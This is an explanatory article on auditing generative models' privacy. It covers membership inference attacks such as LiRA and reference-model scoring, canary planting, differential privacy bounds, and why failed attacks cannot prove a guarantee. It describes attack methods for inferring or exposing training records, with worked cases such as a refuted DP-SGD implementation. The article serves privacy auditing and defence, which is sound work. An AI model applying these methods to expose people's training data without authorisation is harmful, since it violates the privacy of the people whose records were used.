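# What an Attack's Failure Shows About a Generative Model's Privacy

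## What does a privacy audit of a generative model measure?

A generative model learns the patterns in a collection of examples, its training data, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Language models produce text, diffusion models produce images, and other models produce tables of artificial patients or bank customers. A privacy audit tests whether the model or its output reveals anything about individual training records. Auditors usually do this by attacking the model. The most common attack is membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

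Membership can matter even when it sounds trivial. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, gives the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals. Showing that a person's photograph was in the training data reveals that the person has a criminal record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a milder example in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a supposedly anonymous dataset comes from a rowing club's records, anyone who works out that it includes Alex's record learns that Alex rows there.

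Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit the training examples. The model does not normally keep a readable copy of those examples, but traces of particular ones can survive in the weights. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (another word for weights) even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. This matters legally because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The Opinion tells national authorities to judge claims of anonymity case by case, and to accept one only if the likelihood of getting personal data about people in the training set out of the model is insignificant.

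So developers have a reason to test their models, and others have a reason to check. A presentation from the EDPB (2025) lists internal and external audits among the evidence for an anonymity claim, along with tests of resistance to membership inference and other attacks. Hayes and colleagues expected cloud companies to run such attacks before opening a model to outsiders, and regulators to run them when they suspect a company trained on data it had no right to use. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide mostly by Google researchers, adds that privacy software is complicated and a small bug can silently cancel its protection. An attack on the finished model can expose such a bug.

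### The membership inference game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In an audit the auditor plays both parts. A version that suits audits goes like this:

1. The auditor takes a record and tosses a coin. On heads the record goes into the training data, and on tails it stays out.
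2. The auditor trains the model.
3. The attacker receives the record, together with the model or some of its outputs, but does not learn how the coin fell.
4. The attacker computes a score for the record, a number that ought to be higher if the record was in the training data.
5. If the score is above some threshold, the attacker guesses "member". Otherwise the guess is "non-member".

In Carlini and colleagues' version, the coin flip determines whether the record comes from the training set or is a fresh one from the same source. Their attacker can also draw more samples from that source.

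The attacker in this game already has the whole record and only has to determine whether it was in the training data. That makes the task easier than extraction, where the attacker tries to recover the training data from the model.

The game also separates what a model reveals about a person from what it reveals about people in general. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines give the example of a bank that learns from a dataset of old loans that applicants with a certain profile tend not to repay, and then turns away a new applicant who fits it. The bank has inferred something about the applicant, but the applicant's record cannot have leaked from the dataset because it was never there. When the source of an inference is unclear, the guidelines suggest producing the data twice, with and without the person's record, and checking whether the inference works equally well both times. The membership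 game makes the same comparison, but a coin flip decides whether the record is included.

Auditors learn very little from one guess, so they play the game with many records and count the outcomes. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attacker has one score per record and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Members the attacker calls members | Non-members the attacker calls members | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
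|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 740 | 80% | 74% | 53% |
| Middle | 540 | 460 | 54% | 46% | 54% |
| High | 30 | 2 | 3% | 0.2% | 51.4% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. At the middle threshold, the attacker gets 540 members and 540 non-members right, which is 1,080 out of 2,000, or 54%. Random guessing would give 50%, since half the records are members.

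All three of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) depends only on the scores. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and 0.5 is chance level. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold is lowered. Connecting the three invented points and the graph's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.55.

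### How an attacker scores a record

The simplest score uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. But the loss also depends on how easy the record is to predict. A model will predict a plain photograph of a horse, or the sentence "Thanks, see you tomorrow", quite well whether or not it was trained on them, and will do badly on a strange record that was in its training data only once.

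The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, deals with this by asking what score would be normal for the particular record. Carlini and colleagues developed it mainly on image classifiers, which are programs that put labels on pictures, and the procedure is easiest to follow there:

1. The attacker trains a number of shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record and half do not.
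2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian, described by its mean and variance) to the values from the models that had the record, and another to the values from the models that did not.
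4. The attacker takes the same measurement on the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. This ratio is the score.

Suppose the shadow models trained with the record average 4, those trained without it average 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 4.2, that score is about 11 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve, so the attacker has a decent reason to guess "member". For a record that every model predicts well, the two curves would almost coincide, and the ratio would stay close to 1 however confident the target model was.

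This attack requires training many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 in most of their experiments, which was feasible because one of their small image classifiers took six minutes to train. The same shadow models can be used to test many records, since each record is in some of the training samples and missing from others. An offline variant requires less training because it leaves out the models trained on the record. It tests only whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a model trained without the record.

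The idea also applies to generative models, but the measurement changes. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text. This number has the same weakness as the loss, because it mostly reflects how ordinary the text is. Carlini and colleagues also attacked a small GPT-2 language model. The plain loss attack reached 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, and LiRA reached 65.6%.

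Few auditors can afford hundreds of copies of a large language model. A common shortcut is to use one reference model to judge how ordinary the text is. If the developer has fine-tuned an existing model, meaning trained it further on a smaller private collection, the obvious reference is the model as it was before. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score a text c in this way:

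s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model)

Suppose a routine sentence has a log-probability of −41 before fine-tuning and −40 after, for a score of 1, while an odd sentence goes from −190 to −150, for a score of 40. The odd sentence is still far less probable, but fine-tuning raised its log-probability much more, and the attacker is looking for that increase. The reference model provides a rougher correction than LiRA does, because it supplies one number instead of two distributions. It cannot show how much the score would have risen from fine-tuning on other, similar texts alone, so the auditor has to learn that from texts left out of the training data.

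### Canaries and levels of access

To play the game properly, an auditor has to know which records were in the training data, and the members and non-members must not differ in any other systematic way. The auditor can meet both conditions by planting records called canaries in the training data at random and holding back a second set from the same source for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, produced sets of 6,000 canaries, split each set randomly in half, and mixed one half into a collection of emails from the energy company Enron before fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 language model on it. In one set, every canary was a short self-introduction with an invented name, age, address and telephone number. Each planted canary appeared ten times in their main experiments. This repetition can stand in for a secret that appears in many of one person's messages, and it makes leakage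 easier to detect. The auditor also has to decide how strange the canaries should look, since an audit with poorly chosen canaries can miss a leak.

The attacker's access matters as much as the records. An audit always assumes a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, has access to and wants. An attacker with white-box access holds the weights and can inspect every internal calculation, while one with black-box access can only send queries. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben et al., 2025) divides black-box attackers by whether they see the model's confidence scores or only its final answer. For a language model, that is the difference between a service that reports the probability of each token and a chatbot that returns only text. LiRA and the reference-model score both need the probabilities.

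*LOGAN* shows how much an attack's success can depend on the attacker's access to the model. Hayes and colleagues attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from the training images. An attacker with the weights could use the discriminator's output as the membership score, and at best this identified the training images without error. An attacker without the weights had to collect the generator's images, train a separate GAN on them and use its discriminator instead. This identified up to about 80% of the training set. The models were small by present standards, so we can infer little about current ones from these percentages.

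The most restricted attacker has no access to the model. Many organisations use a generative model only to produce a synthetic dataset, a file of artificial records, which they release while keeping the model private. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only the released text and some reference data to compare it with. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) separates model-based audits from data-based ones. A data-based audit still needs a score, and Mitchell and colleagues get one by fine-tuning a fresh language model on the synthetic text and checking whether it assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to the others.

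An attacker with the model's weights can also generate synthetic data, so more access can never make the best possible attack worse. Passing a test against this stronger attacker is better evidence of privacy, but the test may be stricter than the situation requires. In its 2024 Opinion, the EDPB accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only a company's employees can use. An audit result applies to the level of access the auditor tested.

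### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit that covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. It applies to the training procedure, which is random, so training twice on the same data generally produces two different models. It requires that adding or removing any one record barely change the probability of any outcome of training.

In symbols, let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

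Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality has to hold whichever of the two datasets has the extra record. The number ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which a probability may grow, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures, and developers typically set it below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε under one strong and values under ten reasonable, although they also describe the guarantee at ε = 10 as "formally almost vacuous".

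The protection ε provides depends on what counts as one record. If the unit is a single email, a person who wrote fifty of them has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. A guarantee that covers all of a user's emails together is stronger and harder to achieve.

The consequence for attacks follows in one step. Take S to be all the outcomes that would lead the attacker to guess "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's TPR, and if it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition then says that

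TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the same reasoning to the outcomes that lead to the guess "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR). Pradhan and colleagues cite a theorem that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible test for telling D from D′ obeys both limits. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who tolerates an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most 2.7%. With ε = 8 and the same FPR, the first limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out, and the second allows a TPR of up to 99.97%. A proven guarantee with a large ε can therefore still allow an almost perfect attack.

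DP-SGD is the standard way to train a model under such a guarantee. At each training step, it computes separately for each record the change to the weights that would lower that record's loss (its gradient), shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The limit caps each record's influence on the update and the noise masks the influence that remains, so developers can calculate a proven ε and δ from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

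Auditors use the same inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then ε must be at least ln((TPR − δ) / FPR), a lower bound called the empirical epsilon. In the invented table, the high threshold gives ln(3 / 0.2), or about 2.7, and the middle one gives only ln(54 / 46), or about 0.16. But the larger figure is based on only two false positives, and another round of the game might easily have produced six or seven. Allowing for chance in both rates, with 95% confidence, lowers it to about 1, so auditors report the adjusted figure. Without the adjustment, a threshold with no false positives would imply an infinite ε.

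The true ε of a training procedure is the smallest value that would hold against every attack, at every threshold, on every pair of neighbouring datasets. An auditor can try only a few of these combinations, so an audit gives only a lower bound on ε. If the developer of the invented model has proved that ε is at most 8, and the attack shows that it is at least 1, the true value can be anywhere from 1 to 8. A better attack could raise the lower bound without any change to the model.

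## Why does a failed attack not establish a formal guarantee?

One violation is enough to disprove a claimed privacy limit. But an audit tests only a few of the cases that differential privacy covers, so a series of failed attacks doesn't rule out a violation in the others.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, write the difference as two formulas. For a training procedure M and a given δ, the true ε is

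ε*(δ) = ln sup over D, D′ and S of (Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The supremum, or sup, works like a maximum. Here it runs over all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and all sets of outcomes S. The formula for what audits can find has the same ratio:

ε_lb(δ) = ln sup over D, c and S in T of (Pr[M(D + c) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D) ∈ S]

Now the two datasets differ by a canary c, and S must come from T, a family of tests that auditors know how to run. (The full formula takes the larger of this ratio and its inverse.) In practice, auditors also try only some datasets and canaries. A maximum over fewer cases cannot be larger, so the audit's figure is at most the true ε. The two are equal if the auditor picks the worst dataset, the worst canary and the best test, but the auditor cannot tell from the result whether this has happened.

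A failed attack leaves very many cases untested. Mitchell and colleagues planted invented self-introductions in a collection of emails. A guarantee for the same training procedure would also have to cover a person who put a password in a poem, whatever the size or language of the collection.

Modi and colleagues show how far apart the empirical and proven ε can be. Earlier audits of DP-SGD had produced lower bounds within about 30% of the proven ε under several threat models. Modi and colleagues added a filter that scores records during training and drops the outliers, and they proved that it leaves the guarantee of DP-SGD unchanged. When they ran a broad set of published audits on classifiers trained this way, the empirical ε fell to about zero, while the proven ε stayed the same. They accept that either the filtered procedure is more private than the proof shows or auditors need better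 tests. Canaries are usually outliers, so the filter is likely to remove them. Modi and colleagues also checked whether the filter exposed other records instead, and found none that leaked at a rate comparable to a canary under ordinary DP-SGD.

They still consider the audit figure useful as a measure of how well a model resists current attacks, partly because strong proven guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they cite a best accuracy of only 60% for classifiers trained with a proven ε of about 1, compared with more than 99% without privacy. Developers therefore settle for proven values like 8 and hope that the true ε is much lower. It may be, especially if attackers never see the intermediate states of training, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is.

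If the developer trained the model without differential privacy, it has no proven ε, and after a failed attack the true ε could still be anywhere from the attack's lower bound to infinity. For example, if training involves no randomness and adding a record changes the final weights even slightly, the true ε is infinite, because the new weights were impossible without that record. Even then, an attacker who can only chat with the model might do no better than chance at guessing whether the record was in the training data.

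### From accuracy to epsilon

Audit results often come as an accuracy, so it helps to know what accuracy a given ε allows. Take the pure form of differential privacy, where δ is zero. The previous section gave one limit on the guess "member" and one on the guess "non-member":

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

Accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so the left-hand sides add up to twice the accuracy. The right-hand sides add up to e^ε times twice the error rate. Dividing by two gives accuracy ≤ e^ε × (1 − accuracy), or

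accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This ceiling is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. With a nonzero δ, the numerator becomes e^ε + δ, which barely changes the ceiling for the tiny values of δ that developers normally choose.

Under the formula, a proof that ε is at most 0.1 means that no attack can have an expected accuracy above 52.5%. But an attack that reaches only 51% does not show that ε is below 0.1, because an attack's accuracy gives only a lower bound on ε. Solving the inequality for ε gives ε ≥ ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). For 51%, this bound is ln(0.51 / 0.49), or about 0.04, so the true ε could be 0.04 or a much larger value, such as 40.

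The accuracy can even fail to reveal a violation that the attack has found. Here are two attacks, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. We assume that the counts match the attacks' true rates exactly.

| Attack | Members it calls members | Non-members it calls members | Accuracy | What it proves when δ is tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 510 | 490 | 51% | ε ≥ 0.04 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 51% | No finite ε holds |

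Attack A does slightly better than chance on everyone. Attack B guesses "non-member" almost every time, but its "member" guesses are always right. Its TPR is 2% and its FPR is zero, so the limit TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ reduces to 0.02 ≤ δ. No value of ε can satisfy this limit unless δ is at least 0.02. For a dataset of a million records, developers would normally want δ below 0.000001.

Seeing no false positives in a small sample does not show that the true FPR is zero. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a study of audits for face generators, reports that raw error rates often gave an infinite ε even when the two distributions were identical. Auditors therefore apply the confidence adjustment described earlier.

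### If 51% were the best possible

Suppose the auditor had a proof that no attack on any record, even with unlimited computing power, could have an accuracy above 51%. This is much more than any real audit can deliver, and it would answer the objection that Attack A was simply a poor choice and that the auditor should have looked for something like B.

The accuracy of the best attack depends on the total variation distance between the outputs with and without the record. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For an attacker, the event is "I guess member", and the gap is TPR minus FPR. The best accuracy is therefore

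(1 + total variation distance) / 2

An accuracy of 51% corresponds to a distance of 0.02. So for every set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + 0.02

This is differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02. The zero looks perfect, but the δ is enormous.

A procedure that goes through the records one at a time and publishes each in full with probability 2% satisfies the guarantee. Adding Alex's record makes a difference only if the procedure publishes it, so the total variation distance is 0.02. The best attacker guesses "member" if Alex is in the published records and "non-member" otherwise. This is Attack B, with its accuracy of 51%. If the dataset covers a million people, the procedure publishes about 20,000 people's full records.

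A larger ε does not help, because Alex's record appears with probability 2% if it was in the data and zero if it was not, and zero times e^ε is still zero. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) gives a variant in which all the failures happen at once. The algorithm normally outputs nothing of interest, but with probability δ it outputs an identifier unique to the whole dataset. It also has ε = 0, and most people who ran it a few times would see nothing wrong.

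The best attack's accuracy would have to be at most 50.00005% to guarantee a δ of one in a million, and no practical audit can distinguish that from 50.001%. Real audits also report a weaker measure than the best attack's accuracy on the most exposed record. They report one attack's accuracy averaged over many records, which can stay near chance while a few records leak badly.

### Can anyone verify privacy from samples?

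Several groups have found that, without further assumptions, an auditor can achieve very little even by studying the outputs directly instead of trying particular attacks. The auditor would run the training procedure many times on two neighbouring datasets and check whether the distributions of the results are close enough.

Gilbert and McMillan consider a tester that must, with probability at least two-thirds, accept a procedure that has the claimed privacy and reject one that misses it by more than some margin. They prove that no finite number of runs is enough for pure differential privacy, because a violation may show up only in very rare outputs. Suppose one procedure produces a certain output once in a million runs, whether or not Alex's record is in the data. A second produces it once in a million runs with the record and once in a trillion without it. The first has an ε of zero, while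 the second has an ε of at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. An auditor who runs each procedure a thousand times will almost certainly never see the output, and so cannot tell them apart. For any number of runs, someone can construct a similar example with an output so rare that it will probably go unseen.

A nonzero δ lets the tester ignore very rare outputs, which makes the task possible in principle, but it still takes too many runs to be practical. Gilbert and McMillan show that the number of runs must grow at least as fast as 1/α², where α is the error in δ that the tester will tolerate. If α is about as small as a typical δ, which they put at 10⁻⁸, the test needs roughly 10¹⁶ runs, or about 300 million years at one run per second. The number of runs must also grow almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. If the output is a set of weights, even a toy model with a thousand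 16-bit weights has 2^16,000 possible outputs.

They also give a more general reason to expect verification to be difficult. Suppose a tester needs only r runs per dataset to catch every procedure that falls short of the claim. Then for any such procedure, there are two neighbouring datasets that an attacker can tell apart with r outputs. The attacker does this by running the tester on outputs from the unknown dataset alongside outputs from a known one. So if a guarantee can be verified with few runs, an attacker can exploit any violation of it with few outputs. But a strong guarantee is supposed to exclude even violations that take a very large number of outputs to notice.

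Shi and Ma (2025) prove in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* that if an auditor wrongly rejects private procedures at most 5% of the time, there is a badly non-private procedure that the same auditor accepts at least 95% of the time. This holds for any number of runs, and even if the auditor only has to catch violations far beyond the claimed limit.

A numerical example shows how the proof's construction works. Suppose training outputs a whole number between one and a million. Every number is equally likely without Alex's record, but with it the output always comes from a secret list of 1,000 of those numbers. Anyone who has the list can check a single output against it and will be right 99.95% of the time. An auditor without the list sees numbers that look random in both cases. Numbers from the short list do repeat sooner, but the chance of any repeat in ten runs is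 only about 4%. If the auditor can do more runs, a longer list drawn from a larger range will make repeats unlikely again.

The theorem shows that examining a model's outputs alone cannot rule out an attacker who knows something useful that the auditor does not. Attack research has often progressed by finding such knowledge. For example, LiRA succeeded against a GPT-2 model on which the plain loss attack had done no better than chance. The theorem is not evidence that ordinary models contain secret lists, since a developer acting in good faith is unlikely to build such a model.

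#### What assumptions can buy

These results apply to arbitrary procedures. Verification may become possible if the auditor can assume something about the outputs. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove that no algorithm can estimate ε for an arbitrary procedure, at any level of precision and confidence. They also show that a simple histogram can estimate ε if the output is a number in a fixed interval and its probability density changes smoothly enough. In one of their experiments, the histogram needed about 400 times fewer samples than the theory required.

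The weakness is that the auditor may have to trust the provider's claim about smoothness. Gorla and colleagues point out that if the histogram contradicts the provider's claimed ε, the provider must be wrong about either ε or the smoothness. If it agrees, either both claims are true or the outputs are less smooth than claimed and this has made the histogram misleading. They propose a check on smoothness, but it tests only a necessary condition, so outputs that pass may still be less smooth than claimed.

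Shi and Ma use a different assumption, the monotone likelihood ratio. It requires that as the output rises, the evidence for one dataset over the other either always strengthens or always weakens. Two bell curves of equal width satisfy it. The best test is then always a single cut-off, and an auditor with enough samples can check every cut-off and keep both kinds of mistake rare. This result covers only one fixed pair of datasets, and Shi and Ma leave the question of all pairs open.

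Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, assume that the best tests for telling the two distributions apart all belong to some known family of sets. Whether a trade-off function can then be tested from a finite sample depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its sets can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way. Single cut-offs on a line have a VC dimension of two, since they can separate two points in any way but cannot pick out the middle one of three. A valid and useful test exists if the VC dimension is finite, but if it is infinite, they prove that no test on a finite sample can beat guessing in the worst case.

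An auditor of a generative model could try to meet such an assumption by reducing each trained model to one membership score, since scores often follow roughly a bell curve. The conclusion would then apply only to the score, not to the model. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues make the same point about faces. They audit embeddings, lists of numbers that a recognition program computes from each generated image. If the embeddings violate a guarantee, so do the images, because anyone can compute the embeddings from the images. But the images may leak information that the embeddings omit.

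Some audits save compute by training the model only once and testing many records at the same time. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) studies such audits and reports impressive results on DP-SGD. But as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out, the earlier paper's experiments suggest that for some algorithms the lower bound on ε never gets close to the true value, however many records the auditor tests. The 2025 paper also holds that any differentially private algorithm should come with a proof of an upper bound on ε, because differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee.

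### What audits can establish

The same theorems require fewer assumptions when an auditor wants to refute a claim. Shi and colleagues' test keeps false alarms below a chosen rate whatever the distributions look like. It needs the assumption about the family of best tests only to be sure of catching violations. If that assumption is wrong, the auditor may miss a leak, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

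Zareian Jahromi and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The auditor uses one set of data to choose the attack and its threshold, then runs the attack once on held-out data. If the resulting lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false at the stated confidence. Otherwise, they call the audit "inconclusive" and say it cannot by itself justify deployment.

Refuting a privacy guarantee requires a fair comparison between members and non-members. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) studies audits that have only a finished model and existing records to work with. It proves that when the members and non-members overlap too little, an audit with a low false alarm rate may be unable to refute any ε, even for a procedure that has no finite ε. A difference in scores could then come from the records themselves instead of from training.

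*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audits the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, and refutes its privacy claim. The developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art. The model was a small image classifier, but the audit tested the training code's privacy claim, and the same method works for any model that an auditor can train repeatedly.

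The auditors needed one record that the code would fail to protect. They gave 25 test images of digits wrong labels and ran a small trial attack with each to see which leaked most. They added a checkerboard pattern to the corner of that image to make it stand out further. After choosing a loss threshold in another trial, they discarded all the trial models and trained 200,000 new ones, half with the altered image and half without. The attack guessed "member" whenever a model's loss on the image was below the threshold. It guessed "member" for 4,922 of the 100,000 models trained with the image and for 174 of the 100,000 trained without it.

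The raw rates give ln(4,922 / 174), or about 3.3. After a very cautious allowance for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They estimate that they could have rejected the claim with 99% confidence using only 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed that these results violate the claimed guarantee. At the threshold the auditors used, the attack's TPR of 4.9% and FPR of 0.17% give an accuracy of 52.4%, which is below the 55.2% that the claimed ε of 0.21 allows. A different threshold might have given a higher accuracy.

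The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. DP-SGD and its variants must add noise in proportion to the most that one record can change an update. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which divided each record's contribution by 4,096, and then applied the cap. The cap was therefore the correct measure of one record's influence, but the code divided it by 4,096 again and added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers acknowledged the error and began fixing it. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy implementations with very similar mistakes. They also note that failing to expose the problem with their chosen digit would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for every other digit too.

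An auditor who can read the code does not have to depend on attacks. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, argue that attacking the final output of a long program takes too many runs and, even when it works, does not show where the fault is. Their tool looks inside the program:

1. It runs the program on one dataset and records the input and output of every step that adds noise.
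2. It runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each of those steps return the output it recorded the first time.
3. It checks that the values which are not supposed to depend on private data are the same in both runs. If they differ, private data has reached a part of the program that adds no noise to it.
4. It compares the inputs to each noise-adding step. If they differ by more than the program assumed one record could change them, the program adds too little noise.

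In one example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of one. Adding a record changes the doubled count by two, and the tool flags the error without estimating any probabilities.

Cebere and colleagues applied this to 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected the privacy guarantees. The libraries included Opacus, which implements DP-SGD, and Synthcity, which generates synthetic data. They stopped examining each implementation at the first bug, so 13 is a minimum. Their tool depends on the auditor's choice of neighbouring datasets, so a program that passes may still fail on a pair nobody tried.

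## Can average accuracy sit at chance while some records are exposed?

An audit's accuracy is usually an average over thousands of records. If a model leaks a few of them completely and protects the rest, the average can be very close to 50%.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a mechanism called "name and shame". It targets one person, say Alex, and outputs 1 if Alex's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It ignores all other records. The mechanism is useless as a model, but an auditor can test its privacy in the same way as any other training procedure's.

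Suppose the auditor has 2,000 records, including Alex's, and puts a random half of them into the training data. The attacker sees the output and is always right about Alex. The output reveals nothing about the other 1,999 records, so the attacker will call members and non-members "member" equally often among them. A randomly chosen member is Alex with probability 1/2,000, and over many rounds the TPR can exceed the FPR by only that much. In general,

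TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the test, members and non-members together. The best possible accuracy is therefore 50% plus 1/(2|D|).

| Records in the test | Largest gap between TPR and FPR | Best accuracy | Accuracy on Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 50.5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 points | 50.025% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.002 points | 50.001% | 100% |
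| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 50.00005% | 100% |

Adding records that the mechanism protects improves the audit result but does not reduce Alex's risk. The earlier procedure, which published 2% of its records at random, spread a small risk evenly over everyone, whereas this mechanism places all the risk on one person. For Alex the TPR is 100% and the FPR is zero, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy only with δ = 1, which is no protection. A language model that had memorised one customer's letter out of a million, and nothing else, would do about as well as this mechanism in an audit of average accuracy.

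### From accuracy to confident identifications

Early studies of membership inference mostly reported accuracy or AUC. In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) attribute this to how most researchers had set up the membership game, using average members and non-members as targets. Such a game cannot show the risk to an individual record, however high the accuracy.

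Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. They showed why with the plain loss attack, which was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 image classifier but had a TPR of zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently classifies as members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classifies as non-members, it was right every time. So the attack was good at identifying images that the model had not been trained on, which attackers rarely want to know.

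Accuracy can also rank attacks in the wrong order. An older attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about outliers, so it cannot have high accuracy. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 53.5% and the loss attack's was 59.4%, but at an FPR of 0.1% the older attack found 2.2% of the members and the loss attack found none. LiRA had an accuracy of 63.8% and found 8.4% of the members at that FPR. Against the small GPT-2 language model, LiRA's accuracy was slightly higher than on CIFAR-10, but it found only 1.4% of the members at the same FPR.

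The TPR at a low FPR shows whether an attacker can be confident about anyone, but it is still an average over all members. An audit would report a TPR of 4% if every member had a 4% chance of exposure each time the developer trained the model, but also if the same 4% were exposed every time and the rest never were. Name and shame passes this test too, since its TPR at an FPR of zero is only 1/|D|.

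### One image at a time

Aerni and colleagues measured the exposure of each image in CIFAR-10 separately. They used 20,000 classifiers with no privacy defence. Each had trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, arranged so that every image was in the training data of exactly 10,000 models. They took 64 models at random as LiRA's shadow models, attacked the other 19,936, and summarised the scores in two ways:

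1. For each model, they compared the scores of the 25,000 or so members with those of the non-members. They set one threshold for all images so that at most 0.1% of non-members, about 25 images, exceeded it. On average, about 4% of members exceeded it as well, or roughly 1,000 images.
2. For each image, they compared its scores under the models that had trained on it with its scores under the models that had not. They set a threshold for that image alone, again with an FPR of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, the TPR was 99.9%.

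The highest of 50,000 results tends to be inflated by luck. But each result is based on nearly 10,000 models trained with the image and as many trained without it, so luck cannot explain much of the gap between 4% and 99.9%. Other images were also exposed. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the scores of the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the dataset, the TPR was 63%.

Many of the most exposed images had wrong labels, such as a picture of people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous, like a bird on a car, or unusual, like a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings. A classifier can learn to recognise an ordinary ship from thousands of other ships, so training on one more makes little difference. But nothing else in the data would lead it to label that picture of people "truck", so if it does so with high confidence, it has almost certainly memorised the example.

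LiRA's average accuracy on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers is well above 50%, so the average in this experiment was not at chance. The result shows how unequally a real model can leak, and name and shame shows that such inequality can occur even when the average is near 50%.

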